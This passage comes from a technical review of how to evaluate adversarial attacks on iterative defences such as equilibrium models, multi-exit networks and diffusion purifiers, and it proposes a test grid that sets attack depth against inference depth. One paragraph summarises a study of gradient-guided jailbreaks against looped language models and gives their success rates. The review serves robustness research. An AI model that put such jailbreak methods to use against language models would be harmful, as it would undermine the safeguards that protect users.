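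The follow-up suggests that overshoot can't be the full explanation. Yang and colleagues tried 144 attacks, covering every starting state from $z_1$ to $z_8$, every unroll length from one to nine and both values of $\lambda$. Their models classify from $z_7$, the second-to-last state. On the most robust model, with $\lambda = 1$, a single step gave the strongest attack from every starting state, including $z_1$, which is six iterations before the readout. Overshoot is unlikely to explain why a second step from $z_1$ weakened the attack in that case.

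Damping with $\lambda = 0.5$ changed the best unroll length to eight steps from $z_1$, seven from $z_2$, and four or five from the later states. The damped attacks were also stronger, with the best leaving 55.18% accuracy, compared with 59.14% for the best undamped attack. In the follow-up, the group concludes that damped gradients become more accurate as the unroll gets longer, and notes that the first paper had favoured $\lambda = 1$.

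A likely explanation is that Broyden's method can find fixed points that plain repetition of the layer would move away from. Suppose that the layer multiplies a difference in some direction by −1.2. Five undamped steps then enlarge the difference about two and a half times, flipping its sign at each step, and the gradient degrades in the same way. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the factor becomes $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so one step shrinks the difference to a tenth of its size. Damping does not change the fixed point. A short unroll may therefore have looked best in the first paper because the longer ones were unstable, and an attacker who finds that extra steps weaken the attack should try damping before settling on $K = 1$.

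Where the unroll started mattered far less. With damping and the best length for each, all eight starting states left between 55.18% and 55.68%.

### Training and correcting every state

In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial training constrains only the final state, so the others can still go wrong. They add two defences. The first computes the training loss at a randomly chosen state instead of always at the last. The second works at test time, like a purifier inside the solver. After every second iteration, it takes ten small gradient steps on the image, within 8/255, to make the current prediction more confident. They reason that attacked images tend to leave the model undecided between classes. These corrections make the model about eight times slower.

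They tested the additions under two kinds of adversarial training. PGD training fits the model to attacked images, while TRADES fits it to clean images and penalises any change in prediction under attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a limit of 8/255. The intermediate column gives the lowest accuracy among the 144 attacks, each using ten PGD steps.

| Training and additions | Final-state PGD | Best intermediate PGD | AutoAttack |
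|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.55 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
| + image corrections | 53.01 | 51.62 | 49.31 |
| + random-state loss | 51.05 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| + both | 54.91 | 49.22 | 43.79 |
| TRADES | 51.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| + image corrections | 53.74 | 51.41 | 50.52 |
| + random-state loss | 52.67 | 51.10 | 49.64 |
| + both | 56.09 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

The intermediate attacks were stronger than the final-state attack in every row, but only by 0.9 to 5.7 points, compared with more than 22 points for the early readout in the first paper. The advantage is probably smaller here because a model that answers from $z_7$ out of eight states is nearly the same as the model the final-state attack targets, which leaves little mismatch to exploit.

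A difference of a few points between attacks can still reverse the conclusion about a defence. Under PGD training, the two additions together gain 4.4 points against the final-state attack, gain nothing against the best intermediate attack, and lose 3.8 points against AutoAttack. A designer who used only the final-state attack would have adopted a defence that made the model weaker.

Under TRADES, the choice of attack optimiser mattered more than the choice of state. For the model with both additions, computing the loss at the best intermediate state instead of the final one lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and replacing ten-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.7 points. The full defence was then only 1.2 points more robust than plain TRADES, and 2.4 points more robust than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with TRADES.

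In the first paper, AutoAttack was slightly weaker than ten-step PGD, which Yang and colleagues attributed to AutoAttack overfitting to inaccurate gradients. In the follow-up, AutoAttack was stronger in all eight rows after the group had searched for a good starting state and unroll length. When a longer, more careful optimiser does worse than a short one, it usually suggests a problem with the gradient.

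Gradients were far more informative here than in the unconverged model. On the model with both additions under TRADES, the Square attack left 67.00% accuracy on 1,000 images. APGD with unrolled gradients was much stronger, as gradient attacks normally are, and left 53.29% on the full test set.

The image corrections have been tested less thoroughly. Attacks computed on the TRADES model trained with the random-state loss, without any corrections, left the corrected version at 55.19%, and attacks computed on the corrected version left it at 55.18%. Knowing about the corrections may have barely helped because there was nothing to gain, as with the anti-adversary defence. But the attack may also have missed a weakness, since each of its 144 gradients passes through only a few applications of the layer and none passes through the corrections. Hedge Defense and AID-Purifier also looked stronger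 until attacks accounted for how the loop changed the image.

### The missing full-loop attack

None of the 144 attacks differentiates through the solver's steps. Broyden's method consists of ordinary arithmetic and so has derivatives, although Yang and colleagues treat the intermediate states as non-differentiable. Implementations normally don't store the solver operations that backpropagation would need, because saving that memory is one of the attractions of equilibrium models. Storing them for eight iterations should be manageable, since attackers of diffusion purifiers have backpropagated through a hundred.

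Such an attack would give the gradient of the state the model answers from, whether or not the solver had converged. It would also show how much of the remaining robustness is due to errors in the short unroll. The comparison would be especially useful for the unconverged model, because the Square attack proves that a much better perturbation exists for most images.

Newer designs could make exact gradients routine. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) describe gradient calculation in standard equilibrium models as approximate and propose a version that allows exact gradients with far fewer layer evaluations. They use it to improve training on language and image tasks, not for attacks. An attacker could use the same gradients against a model of this kind, but not against an existing model with a standard solver.

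Even with exact derivatives, an attacker faces another difficulty, because an equilibrium equation can have several solutions. As PGD changes the image, the solver may jump from one fixed point to another, and the derivative at the old one does not predict the jump. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) addresses which equilibrium a solver selects. Its method changes the input gradually along a chosen path and follows one equilibrium through a region where the calculation is certified, even if repeating the layer would not converge. An attacker could use this to tell whether the search failed or the solver switched solutions.

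Most newer work on the robustness of equilibrium models proposes defences or certificates. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), in its review of the field, still cites the first paper by Yang and colleagues for the correct way to attack these models. Certificates avoid the masking problem because they give a lower bound on robustness without searching for a perturbation. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends them to large image data sets, which earlier methods for equilibrium models could not handle. It uses random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and bases its guarantee on how consistently they get the same label. Running a solver for every copy is slow, so the method reuses information from earlier copies, which makes it up to seven times faster. But the guarantee covers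 the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't show how robust the original model is when it answers from one run.

In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent test of how an attack's success depends on the depth it was built for and the depth the model answers from. They used language models that repeat a block of layers and can answer after any repetition. They built jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, for each of four depths and tried every set at all four. On the smaller of their two models before safety training, gradient-guided jailbreaks succeeded 74% of the time at the depth they were built for and 55% at the others. When an attacker could try the prompts from all four depths, at least one succeeded 90% of the time, partly because the attacker had more attempts. Matching the depth was not always best. On the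 larger model after preference training, prompts built for the second depth succeeded 66% of the time at the third, compared with 63% for prompts built for the third.

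## Attacks on networks that can stop early

A multi-exit network can stop at a different depth for each image, whereas an equilibrium model with an early readout uses the same state for every image. It is an ordinary network with small classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths, so that it can stop early on easy images and save computation. Under the usual rule, described in *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the network stops at the first exit whose confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, exceeds a preset threshold. If no exit exceeds the threshold, the network uses the last exit's prediction.

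Each layer of a multi-exit network usually has its own weights, and features at different depths can have different formats, so the network is not a loop. But its exits share layers. The path to exit 3 includes every layer on the path to exit 1, much as a long run of a loop includes a short one. Multi-exit networks can therefore also be used to test whether an attack on one depth carries over to another. Backpropagation usually works well in ordinary networks of this size, so if an attack on one exit fails at another, a bad gradient is an unlikely reason.

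### Single-exit, average and max-average attacks

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, introduced the standard attacks on these networks. Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of exit $i$, $L$ the number of exits, $y$ the true label and $\ell$ the classification loss. The single-exit attack ignores every exit except one:

$$x_i^{\text{single}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_i(x'), y).$$

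The average attack raises the mean loss over all exits:

$$x^{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ell(f_j(x'), y).$$

The max-average attack runs the single-exit attack once per exit and keeps whichever of the $L$ images has the highest mean loss:

$$x^{\text{max}} = x_{i^*}^{\text{single}}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ell(f_j(x_i^{\text{single}}), y).$$

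With a perfect search, the average attack would always reach a mean loss at least as high as the max-average attack does, since the max-average attack chooses from only $L$ candidates.

None of these objectives includes the stopping rule. The loss of the deployed network is $\ell(f_{e(x')}(x'), y)$, where $e(x')$ is the exit that the altered image takes. A very small change to the image usually leaves $e(x')$ the same, so even the gradient of this loss does not indicate when the next step will cross a threshold and change the exit.

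### A network with three exits

Suppose that there are two classes and that each exit gives a score, positive for the right class and negative for the wrong one. The network stops at the first exit whose score is at least 2.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a confidence of about 92%. The attacker changes two pixels by $p$ and $q$, each between −1 and 1 in units of the perturbation limit, and the scores are

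$$s_1 = 1 + 2p, \qquad s_2 = 4 - 4p - q, \qquad s_3 = 5 - 2p - 5q.$$

For simplicity, let the loss at each exit be minus its score.

| Attack | $p$, $q$ | Scores at exits 1, 2, 3 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 4, 5 | Right, from exit 2 |
| Exit 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 8, 7 | Right, from exit 2 |
| Exit 2, exit 3, average or max-average | 1, 1 | 3, −1, −2 | Right, from exit 1 |
| One that allows for the stopping rule | 0.5, 1 | 2, 1, −1 | Wrong, from exit 3 |

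The attack on exit 1 fools that exit but leaves its confidence below its threshold, so the image moves on to exit 2, where the attack has raised confidence in the correct label. Attacking exit 2, where the unaltered image stops, also fails. It fools exits 2 and 3, but it raises exit 1's confidence in the correct label enough that the network stops there. The average and max-average attacks produce the same image and fail for the same reason. A smaller change to $p$ works because it keeps exit 1's confidence below its threshold.

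PGD could find a successful image before its last step if the attacker checked the network's prediction after each one. However, raising both pixels together fools the network only while they are between about 0.71 and 0.75, so steps of a quarter of the limit would miss that range. A more reliable attack would choose an exit, raise the loss there and add a penalty whenever an earlier exit becomes confident in the right label.

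The result also depends on the stopping rule. Some networks stop when two exits in a row predict the same label. Under that rule, the image at (0.5, 1) does not fool the network, but the image at (1, 1) does, because exits 2 and 3 predict the same wrong label.

### How far an attack carries to other exits

In *NEO-KD*, Ham and colleagues (2023) measured how well attacks transferred between every pair of exits in a seven-exit CIFAR-100 network trained on max-average attacks. They kept only images that all seven exits classified correctly, then ran 50 PGD steps against one exit at a time. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that fooled each exit, for four of the seven.

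| Exit attacked | Exit 1 fooled | Exit 4 fooled | Exit 6 fooled | Exit 7 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.55 | 17.77 | 12.59 | 12.89 |
| 4 | 27.30 | 73.32 | 24.63 | 23.38 |
| 6 | 19.86 | 22.53 | 76.84 | 41.66 |
| 7 | 16.38 | 17.63 | 35.59 | 80.03 |

Ham and colleagues describe this transfer as high, and it is a problem for a defender who hopes that the exits will fail independently. But it is low for an attacker who has chosen the wrong exit. Attacking the last exit directly succeeds there 80% of the time, compared with 42% when the attack targets the exit before it and 13% when it targets the first. Attacks using coarse surrogates for DiffPure lost far less, but those surrogates imitated the whole purification process, whereas an early exit has its own classifier and lacks the later layers.

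Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attacked the final exit of multi-exit versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, and recorded the earliest exit whose label changed. When the attack had full access to the network, more than 77% of the adversarial images changed the label at the first exit, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial images made on a separate network fooled the first exit less often. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, where the first exit comes after only two layers, more than 45% of them failed to fool it.

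Training may explain part of the disagreement, since Ham and colleagues had trained their network on attacked images, but the way each paper counted changed labels may explain more. An early exit makes more mistakes than the last one. If Haque and Yang compared the early exit's label with the final exit's original answer, they would have counted images as changed that the first exit got wrong even before the attack. Ham and colleagues excluded such images, so their figures are better evidence of transfer.

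In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) also found that attacks transferred weakly between layers. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each layer of a 152-layer network and attacked one layer at a time, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected layers in the same group. They used this finding to build a defence that combines the scores from several layers with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the answer. They also added noise and fed the network several resolutions of the image at once.

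An attack on many layers together defeated the defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers' scores, attacked that version and transferred the images to the real defence. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 54.0% under direct PGD to 32.6%. Averaging over random runs, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to 11.3%. Weak transfer between single depths therefore does not prevent one perturbation from fooling most depths at once. The plain mean also helped by giving the attack a better gradient, which Zhang and colleagues found that CrossMax masked.

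Haque and Yang's Early Attack tries to change the label at every exit except the last. It succeeded on 81% to 97% of images in four of six combinations of network and data set, and on 35% and 11% in the other two. When the attack succeeds, a deployed network that stops early gives the wrong label, but a tester who checks only the last exit sees no error. The attack penalises large perturbations but doesn't cap their size, so these rates aren't comparable with results under a limit of 8/255.

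### Accuracy at each exit

Ham and colleagues also report robust accuracy separately for each exit, as if a time limit made every image stop there. The table shows their results in percent on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The first three rows are for a network with ordinary adversarial training on all exits.

| Training and attack | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 |
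|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 43.10 | 47.64 | 50.36 | 50.58 | 50.70 |
| Ordinary, max-average | 31.30 | 32.38 | 32.52 | 31.42 | 31.56 |
| Ordinary, average | 25.22 | 27.34 | 28.94 | 28.06 | 28.48 |
| NEO-KD, average | 28.24 | 31.14 | 30.58 | 31.58 | 31.24 |

Without an attack, the last exit is almost eight points more accurate than the first. Under the max-average attack, they are nearly equally accurate. Ham and colleagues explain that images made against later exits tend to have a higher total loss, so the average and max-average attacks both concentrate on those exits. The table supports this more strongly for the max-average attack. Under that attack, exit 1 keeps 73% of its original accuracy and exit 5 keeps 62%, compared with 59% and 56% under the average attack.

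A few very large terms can dominate the average loss, as they did with the capsule votes, so a high average loss does not mean that many exits are wrong. In the full CIFAR-100 transfer results, attacking exit 4 fooled 34% of the exits on average, and attacking exit 7 fooled 29%. If the later exits produce larger losses, the max-average attack may often keep an image that fools fewer exits than another candidate.

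The average attack was the stronger of the two throughout. On CIFAR-100, it still led by about six points when Ham and colleagues trained on average attacks instead of max-average images, which could have favoured it.

The NEO-KD defence trains each exit's output on an attacked image to imitate the combined outputs of neighbouring exits on the clean image. It also assigns different wrong classes to different exits, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. This lowered the average transfer of attacks to other exits from 23.68% to 20.12% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the average attack from 38.00%, 41.42% and 40.70% at the three exits to 41.67%, 45.38% and 45.54%. Those gains might shrink if each exit were attacked separately, because exits trained to make different mistakes could pull the average attack's gradient in conflicting directions.

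### Attacks on the stopping rule

An attacker may want to waste computation instead of changing the label. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) used a score called efficacy to measure how well a network uses its early exits. Efficacy is near 1 if most images stop very early and 0 if none do. Attacks on the label usually did not slow the networks down. On a multi-exit VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the average attack cut accuracy from 89% to 10% and raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85, because the early exits gave wrong labels with high confidence. The max-average attack cut accuracy to 27% and raised efficacy to 0.81.

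The DeepSloth slowdown attack pushes every early exit towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that no exit is confident enough to stop. Efficacy fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 13%, but a variant that favoured the true label kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02. An attacker can therefore defeat the stopping rule with little effect on the label. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes later attacks that exploit the same weakness through the training data.

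### What an evaluation must fix

A robust accuracy figure for a multi-exit network means little without the exit rule, including its thresholds. Ham and colleagues set their thresholds by ranking validation images by confidence and sending a chosen number to each exit. When an image exits, their network averages that exit's prediction with those of all earlier exits. They tested the network with adversarial images from the average and max-average attacks. The objectives of these attacks include neither the thresholds nor this averaging of predictions, so an attack on the actual rule might have lowered accuracy further.

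The evaluator also has to say which exits an attack must fool to count as successful. Ham and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and counted an image as adversarial only if it fooled all seven exits. NEO-KD's accuracy averaged 39.35% across the exits, compared with 22.82% under 100-step PGD. The strict criterion probably caused much of this gap, because AutoAttack would by default return the original image if the altered one fooled only six exits. When a confidence rule selects the exit, an attack only has to fool that exit.

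The last choice is how much to assume the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the stopping thresholds and should use them. Haque and Yang argue that real attackers are more likely to recover the underlying static network than its stopping rule, which would justify testing attacks on the final exit alone. However, the exit taken is hard to hide because later exits take longer. Tian and colleagues identified it from response time with over 99% accuracy, but their attacker runs the cloud service and can time each query there. A remote user would have to allow for network delays.

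## Tests that show whether a shortened attack is misleading

Many published comparisons change the attack depth together with something else, such as the optimiser, the number of random runs or the test images. An evaluator can test whether a shortened attack fairly measures a particular defence's robustness by varying the attack depth $K$ and the inference depth $N$ separately and holding everything else constant.

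### A grid of attack depth against inference depth

The evaluator makes one set of perturbed images at each attack depth and tests every set at each inference depth $N$. With a shortened loop, the perturbed images don't depend on $N$, so six attack depths need only six attacks. A truncated backward pass still runs the real defence forward, so it needs a new attack for every pair of depths and belongs in a separate grid.

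The readout has to stay the same throughout, including the number of purifications and the rule for combining them. On DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy when they purified each attacked image once and 30.86% when a single error in 20 purifications counted as a success for the attacker, although the attack budgets also differed.

A purifier's noise level has to stay the same too. *ADBM* reports that raising DiffPure's noise level from 100 to 150, with five denoising steps throughout, increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and cut clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. A designer who lengthened the loop by adding noise could mistake the effect of the noise for an effect of depth.

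Each attack gets the same amount of computation, for example 64,000 differentiated iterations per image. This allows 100 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step at $K = 32$, or 200 steps with 40 runs per step at $K = 8$.

Finally, the evaluator takes the worst case for each image. Let $c_N(x)$ be 1 if the defence at depth $N$ labels $x$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $x_i^{(K)}$ be image $i$ after the attack at depth $K$. The worst-case accuracy on $n$ images is

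$$R(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_K\, c_N\big(x_i^{(K)}\big).$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends taking the worst result for each image across all attacks, rather than the lowest average for any single attack, because different attacks may break different images. With a randomised defence, this minimum also includes failures caused by unlucky noise draws, as happens with repeated purification. The evaluator should therefore choose the most harmful version of each image using one set of noise draws, then score that version on fresh draws.

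To test whether using intermediate states strengthens the attack, the evaluator can add an attack that combines an exact full-loop gradient with label-based losses on those states. Adding any attack cannot raise worst-case accuracy and may lower it, so the fair comparison is with adding an extra restart of the plain full-loop attack.

### Reading the grid

The figures below are invented. They give robust accuracy in percent for one purifier deployed at three depths.

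| Inference depth $N$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ | $K=32$ | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58 | 47 | 42 | 42 | – | – | 41 |
| 16 | 66 | 60 | 54 | 47 | 39 | – | 38 |
| 32 | 70 | 62 | 55 | 49 | 53 | 61 | 44 |

At $N = 8$, accuracy levels off from $K = 4$, so an attack through four iterations is adequate and leaves computation for other tests. But every attack in the row may share a fault, so levelling off does not prove robustness. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports that accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks stopped falling at five random runs. All of those attacks used the adjoint method, so they shared a poor gradient.

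At $N = 16$, accuracy keeps falling until the attack reaches the full depth. A tester who stopped at $K = 4$ would overstate robustness by 15 points, so testing this defence requires a full-loop attack.

At $N = 32$, accuracy falls until $K = 8$ and then rises by 12 points. As with the purifiers that repeat the whole process, when the shorter attack lowers accuracy more, it suggests that the longer attack's gradient is degraded or its loss is harder to optimise. The evaluator can start the 32-iteration attack from the images that the eight-iteration attack produced. If the loss rises further, the longer attack's gradient is useful near those images, but the attack had trouble reaching them. If it doesn't, the gradient may be bad, or the attack may already be at a local maximum.

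A better loss may help in either case. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences. Most of these attacks involved building a loss that gradient descent could optimise, choosing a method to optimise it, and repeating both steps based on the results.

The grid also shows that looking at only one column or the diagonal can be misleading. With $K$ fixed at 4, going from 8 to 16 iterations seems to add 12 points of robustness, but worst-case accuracy falls by three. With $K$ equal to $N$, going from 16 to 32 seems to add 22 points, but worst-case accuracy rises by only six. Lee and Kim's three experiments with varied denoising steps correspond to one column, the diagonal and the last row of such a grid.

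Using the same images in every cell makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two attacks disagree on 60 images out of 1,000, with one succeeding on 40 of them and the other on 20. Their success rates differ by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

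### Comparing the short and full gradients

The grid shows that an attack fails but not why. If the full-loop gradient $g$ is affordable on even a few images, the evaluator can compare it directly with the short gradient $\hat g$:

$$\cos(g,\hat g) = \frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\hat g\rVert}, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

The second measure, the weighted sign agreement $A$, is the rise in loss from a small sign step as a fraction of the largest possible rise, so it suits PGD better than the cosine does. For the earlier example with $g = (1, 2)$ and $\hat g = (5, -1)$, the cosine is +0.26 and half the signs match, but $A$ is −1/3 and the step lowers the loss. The evaluator should measure agreement throughout the attack, since gradients that agree at the clean image may diverge later.

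With a randomised defence, even two estimates of the same gradient disagree. If the noise in a single run has 20 times the squared length of the true gradient, two independent averages over 20 runs have a cosine of only about 0.5, and averages over 80 runs about 0.8. A short gradient with a cosine of 0.5 to the full one could therefore be perfect. To correct for this, the evaluator estimates each gradient twice with independent noise and computes

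$$\frac{\cos(\hat g_K, \hat g_N)}{\sqrt{\cos(\hat g_K, \hat g_K')\,\cos(\hat g_N, \hat g_N')}},$$

where the prime marks the second estimate.

Agreement with the full gradient is not useful evidence if that gradient is uninformative. For the energy-based purifier with leaky ReLU activations, BPDA and the full gradient agree exactly, but neither reflects how the purifier responds to a perturbation. To test the gradient, an evaluator can fix the noise, take a step of realistic size and check whether the defence's loss rises by roughly the predicted amount. This check should also expose many coding errors like those Kassis and colleagues found.

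### Perturbations that the later iterations undo

A shortened attack can fail because it doesn't fool even the shortened loop, or because it fools that loop but the remaining iterations correct the error. Counting these failures separately shows whether the search was too weak or the attack was optimized against the wrong target.

If the invented cell with $K = 4$ and $N = 16$ covers 1,000 images, the four-iteration copy mislabels 700 of them after the attack. The full defence still mislabels 430 of those, so the later iterations correct 270, or 39%. The full defence also mislabels 30 images that the copy labelled correctly, for a total of 460 errors and an accuracy of 54%. The search worked well but the attack had the wrong target, so more PGD steps at $K = 4$ would probably help less than a larger $K$. In the cell with $K = N = 32$, there are no later iterations, so the low success rate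 must come from the gradient, the search or real robustness.

Randomness can also undo perturbations, so the evaluator should rerun the successful images on the four-iteration copy with fresh noise. If 15% of the successes disappear, the later iterations are responsible only for losses beyond that 15%. These counts should exclude images that either depth mislabels without an attack.

### Gradient-free attacks and planted examples

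A gradient-free attack on the full loop targets the actual classifier and doesn't need backpropagation. It has less information than a gradient attack, so Carlini and colleagues expect it to do worse on almost every image. If it does better, as the Square attack did on the equilibrium model that never settled, the gradients are probably masked.

A gradient-free attack's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since it can fail for lack of queries. In its original evaluation, the anti-adversary defence had 86.0% accuracy under attacks that see only the predicted label, the same as the model without the defence. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a more efficient attack of this kind, with 10,000 queries per image and measured 66.6% in both cases. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks, so a purifier that resists one may still be vulnerable.

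Zimmermann and colleagues propose modifying the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then checking whether the attack finds it. An attack that fails is too weak to measure robustness. The test could have exposed eleven of thirteen published evaluations of defences that others later broke. For an iterative defence, the evaluator would create these guaranteed examples at depth $N$ and run the attack at depth $K$. The test needs a linear last layer, which the classifier behind a purifier usually has.

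### When randomness or budget looks like depth

The number of random runs can matter as much as the number of iterations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96% when the attack averaged over ten runs instead of one. Lee and Kim had lowered it by almost the same amount, 13 points, by increasing their surrogate from four steps to ten. An evaluator who changed both settings at once could easily attribute the drop to the wrong one.

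Fixing the noise helps to separate the effect of randomness from the effect of depth. On a smaller diffusion purifier, Liu and colleagues measured 47.27% accuracy against an ordinary attacker. Accuracy was 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added at the start, 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise added during denoising, and 16.80% when the attacker knew both. Depth was the same in all four tests, so randomness alone accounted for the 30-point difference.

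Running the grid with fixed noise separates the effect of depth from the effect of randomness. This is only a diagnostic, because a real attacker rarely knows the noise draws. It is easiest with deterministic denoising, because a surrogate that adds noise at five steps cannot reuse the draws from a hundred-step run.

Some of the gap between known and unknown noise may remain even with good averaging. Liu and colleagues found that a single step computed from the average gradient over 128 known sets of noise raised the loss much less than a step aimed at one set. They conclude that no single direction works well for every set. If so, randomness provides some real protection.

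When every attack gets the same total computation, deeper attacks get fewer steps and fewer random runs, which alone could explain the rise at $N = 32$ in the invented grid. The evaluator should repeat that row with the same number of steps and runs at every $K$. If the rise disappears, the long gradient is sound but needs more computation, and a short attack is the better choice when computation is limited. If the rise remains after the evaluator doubles the steps and runs, the gradient or the loss is the likelier cause.

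### Published checklists

Carlini and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspicious of an attack:

- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so it should never do worse. SOAP's original evaluation showed this sign.
- **A larger perturbation limit lowers the success rate.** The larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation.
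- **Accuracy stays above chance at a very large limit.** If the attacker can change each value by half its range, every image can become the same grey picture, and no classifier can do better than guess.
- **Doubling the PGD iterations lowers accuracy.** The attack had not finished.
- **Transfer, random noise or a gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has more information and should be able to use it.
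- **The attack still fails with the randomness fixed.** Randomness can't be the reason for the failure, so the attack probably has a fault.

They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every check. The doubling check covers PGD iterations but not the attack depth $K$. A natural extension for iterative defences is to also double $K$ until it reaches $N$.

Croce and colleagues extended this advice to defences that compute at test time. The table gives their six recommendations and the reasoning behind them.

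| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Transfer attacks from the static classifier and other models, and keep high-loss images that failed | Transfer avoids the loop's gradient, and near misses may succeed on the defence |
| Compare the defence with its static classifier under black-box attacks | Masked gradients cannot cause a gain under attacks that use no gradients |
| Attack the full defence with strong white-box methods where possible | The attack can then respond to what the loop does |
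| If gradients fail, try several forms of BPDA, including gradients at intermediate states | The loop may have steps without derivatives or gradients that vanish |
| Average over random runs, or fix the seed at each attack step | Otherwise noise can dominate the gradient |
| Design an attack for the particular defence | Attacks built for static classifiers may miss its weakness |

Croce and colleagues advise using other models as surrogates partly because of ATLD+, a defence that repairs the image in one step. Its designers found that adversarial images made on a different adversarially trained network fooled ATLD+ more often than those made on its own static classifier. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the static classifier masked its gradients. They attacked the whole defence directly and cut its accuracy from a reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

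Fixing the seed showed that randomness contributed little to the robustness of the purifier that uses a contrastive network. Accuracy was 58.4% with averaging over 16 runs and 56.4% with a fixed seed.

Some of these checks can run automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) defines six measurable signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong and links them to fixes. Checking more than 15 models for these signs showed that most of the reported evaluations were flawed.

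### Attack depth in recent guidance

Recent guidance for purifiers is mostly to use full gradients, which means setting $K$ equal to $N$. The DiffBreak toolkit from Kassis and colleagues and the MEFA framework from Du and colleagues both compute full gradients. *TARO* sets a similar standard for purifiers that optimise at test time, and adds a further check with a version of AutoAttack that differentiates through the complete optimisation.

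Other papers, including *NADD*, allow a shorter attack when memory runs out. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports the mismatch between attack and defence unusually clearly. Its PGD attack on GDMP uses six denoising steps per round, compared with 36 in the original defence, and its BPDA attack uses ten, compared with 50. These figures show how much of the loop each attack covered, but results at one attack depth don't show whether accuracy had levelled off.

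Evaluations sometimes use a weaker attack to make results comparable. *AMRM-Pure* acknowledges that AutoAttack is weak against diffusion defences but uses it to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training.

Each of these protocols specifies a single attack depth for a given test. Testing a range of depths need not take much more computation. Six attacks on DiffPure, each with the budget of Lee and Kim's 20-step surrogate, would take 480,000 runs of the denoising network per image, compared with 400,000 for the single full-gradient attack in *ADBM*.
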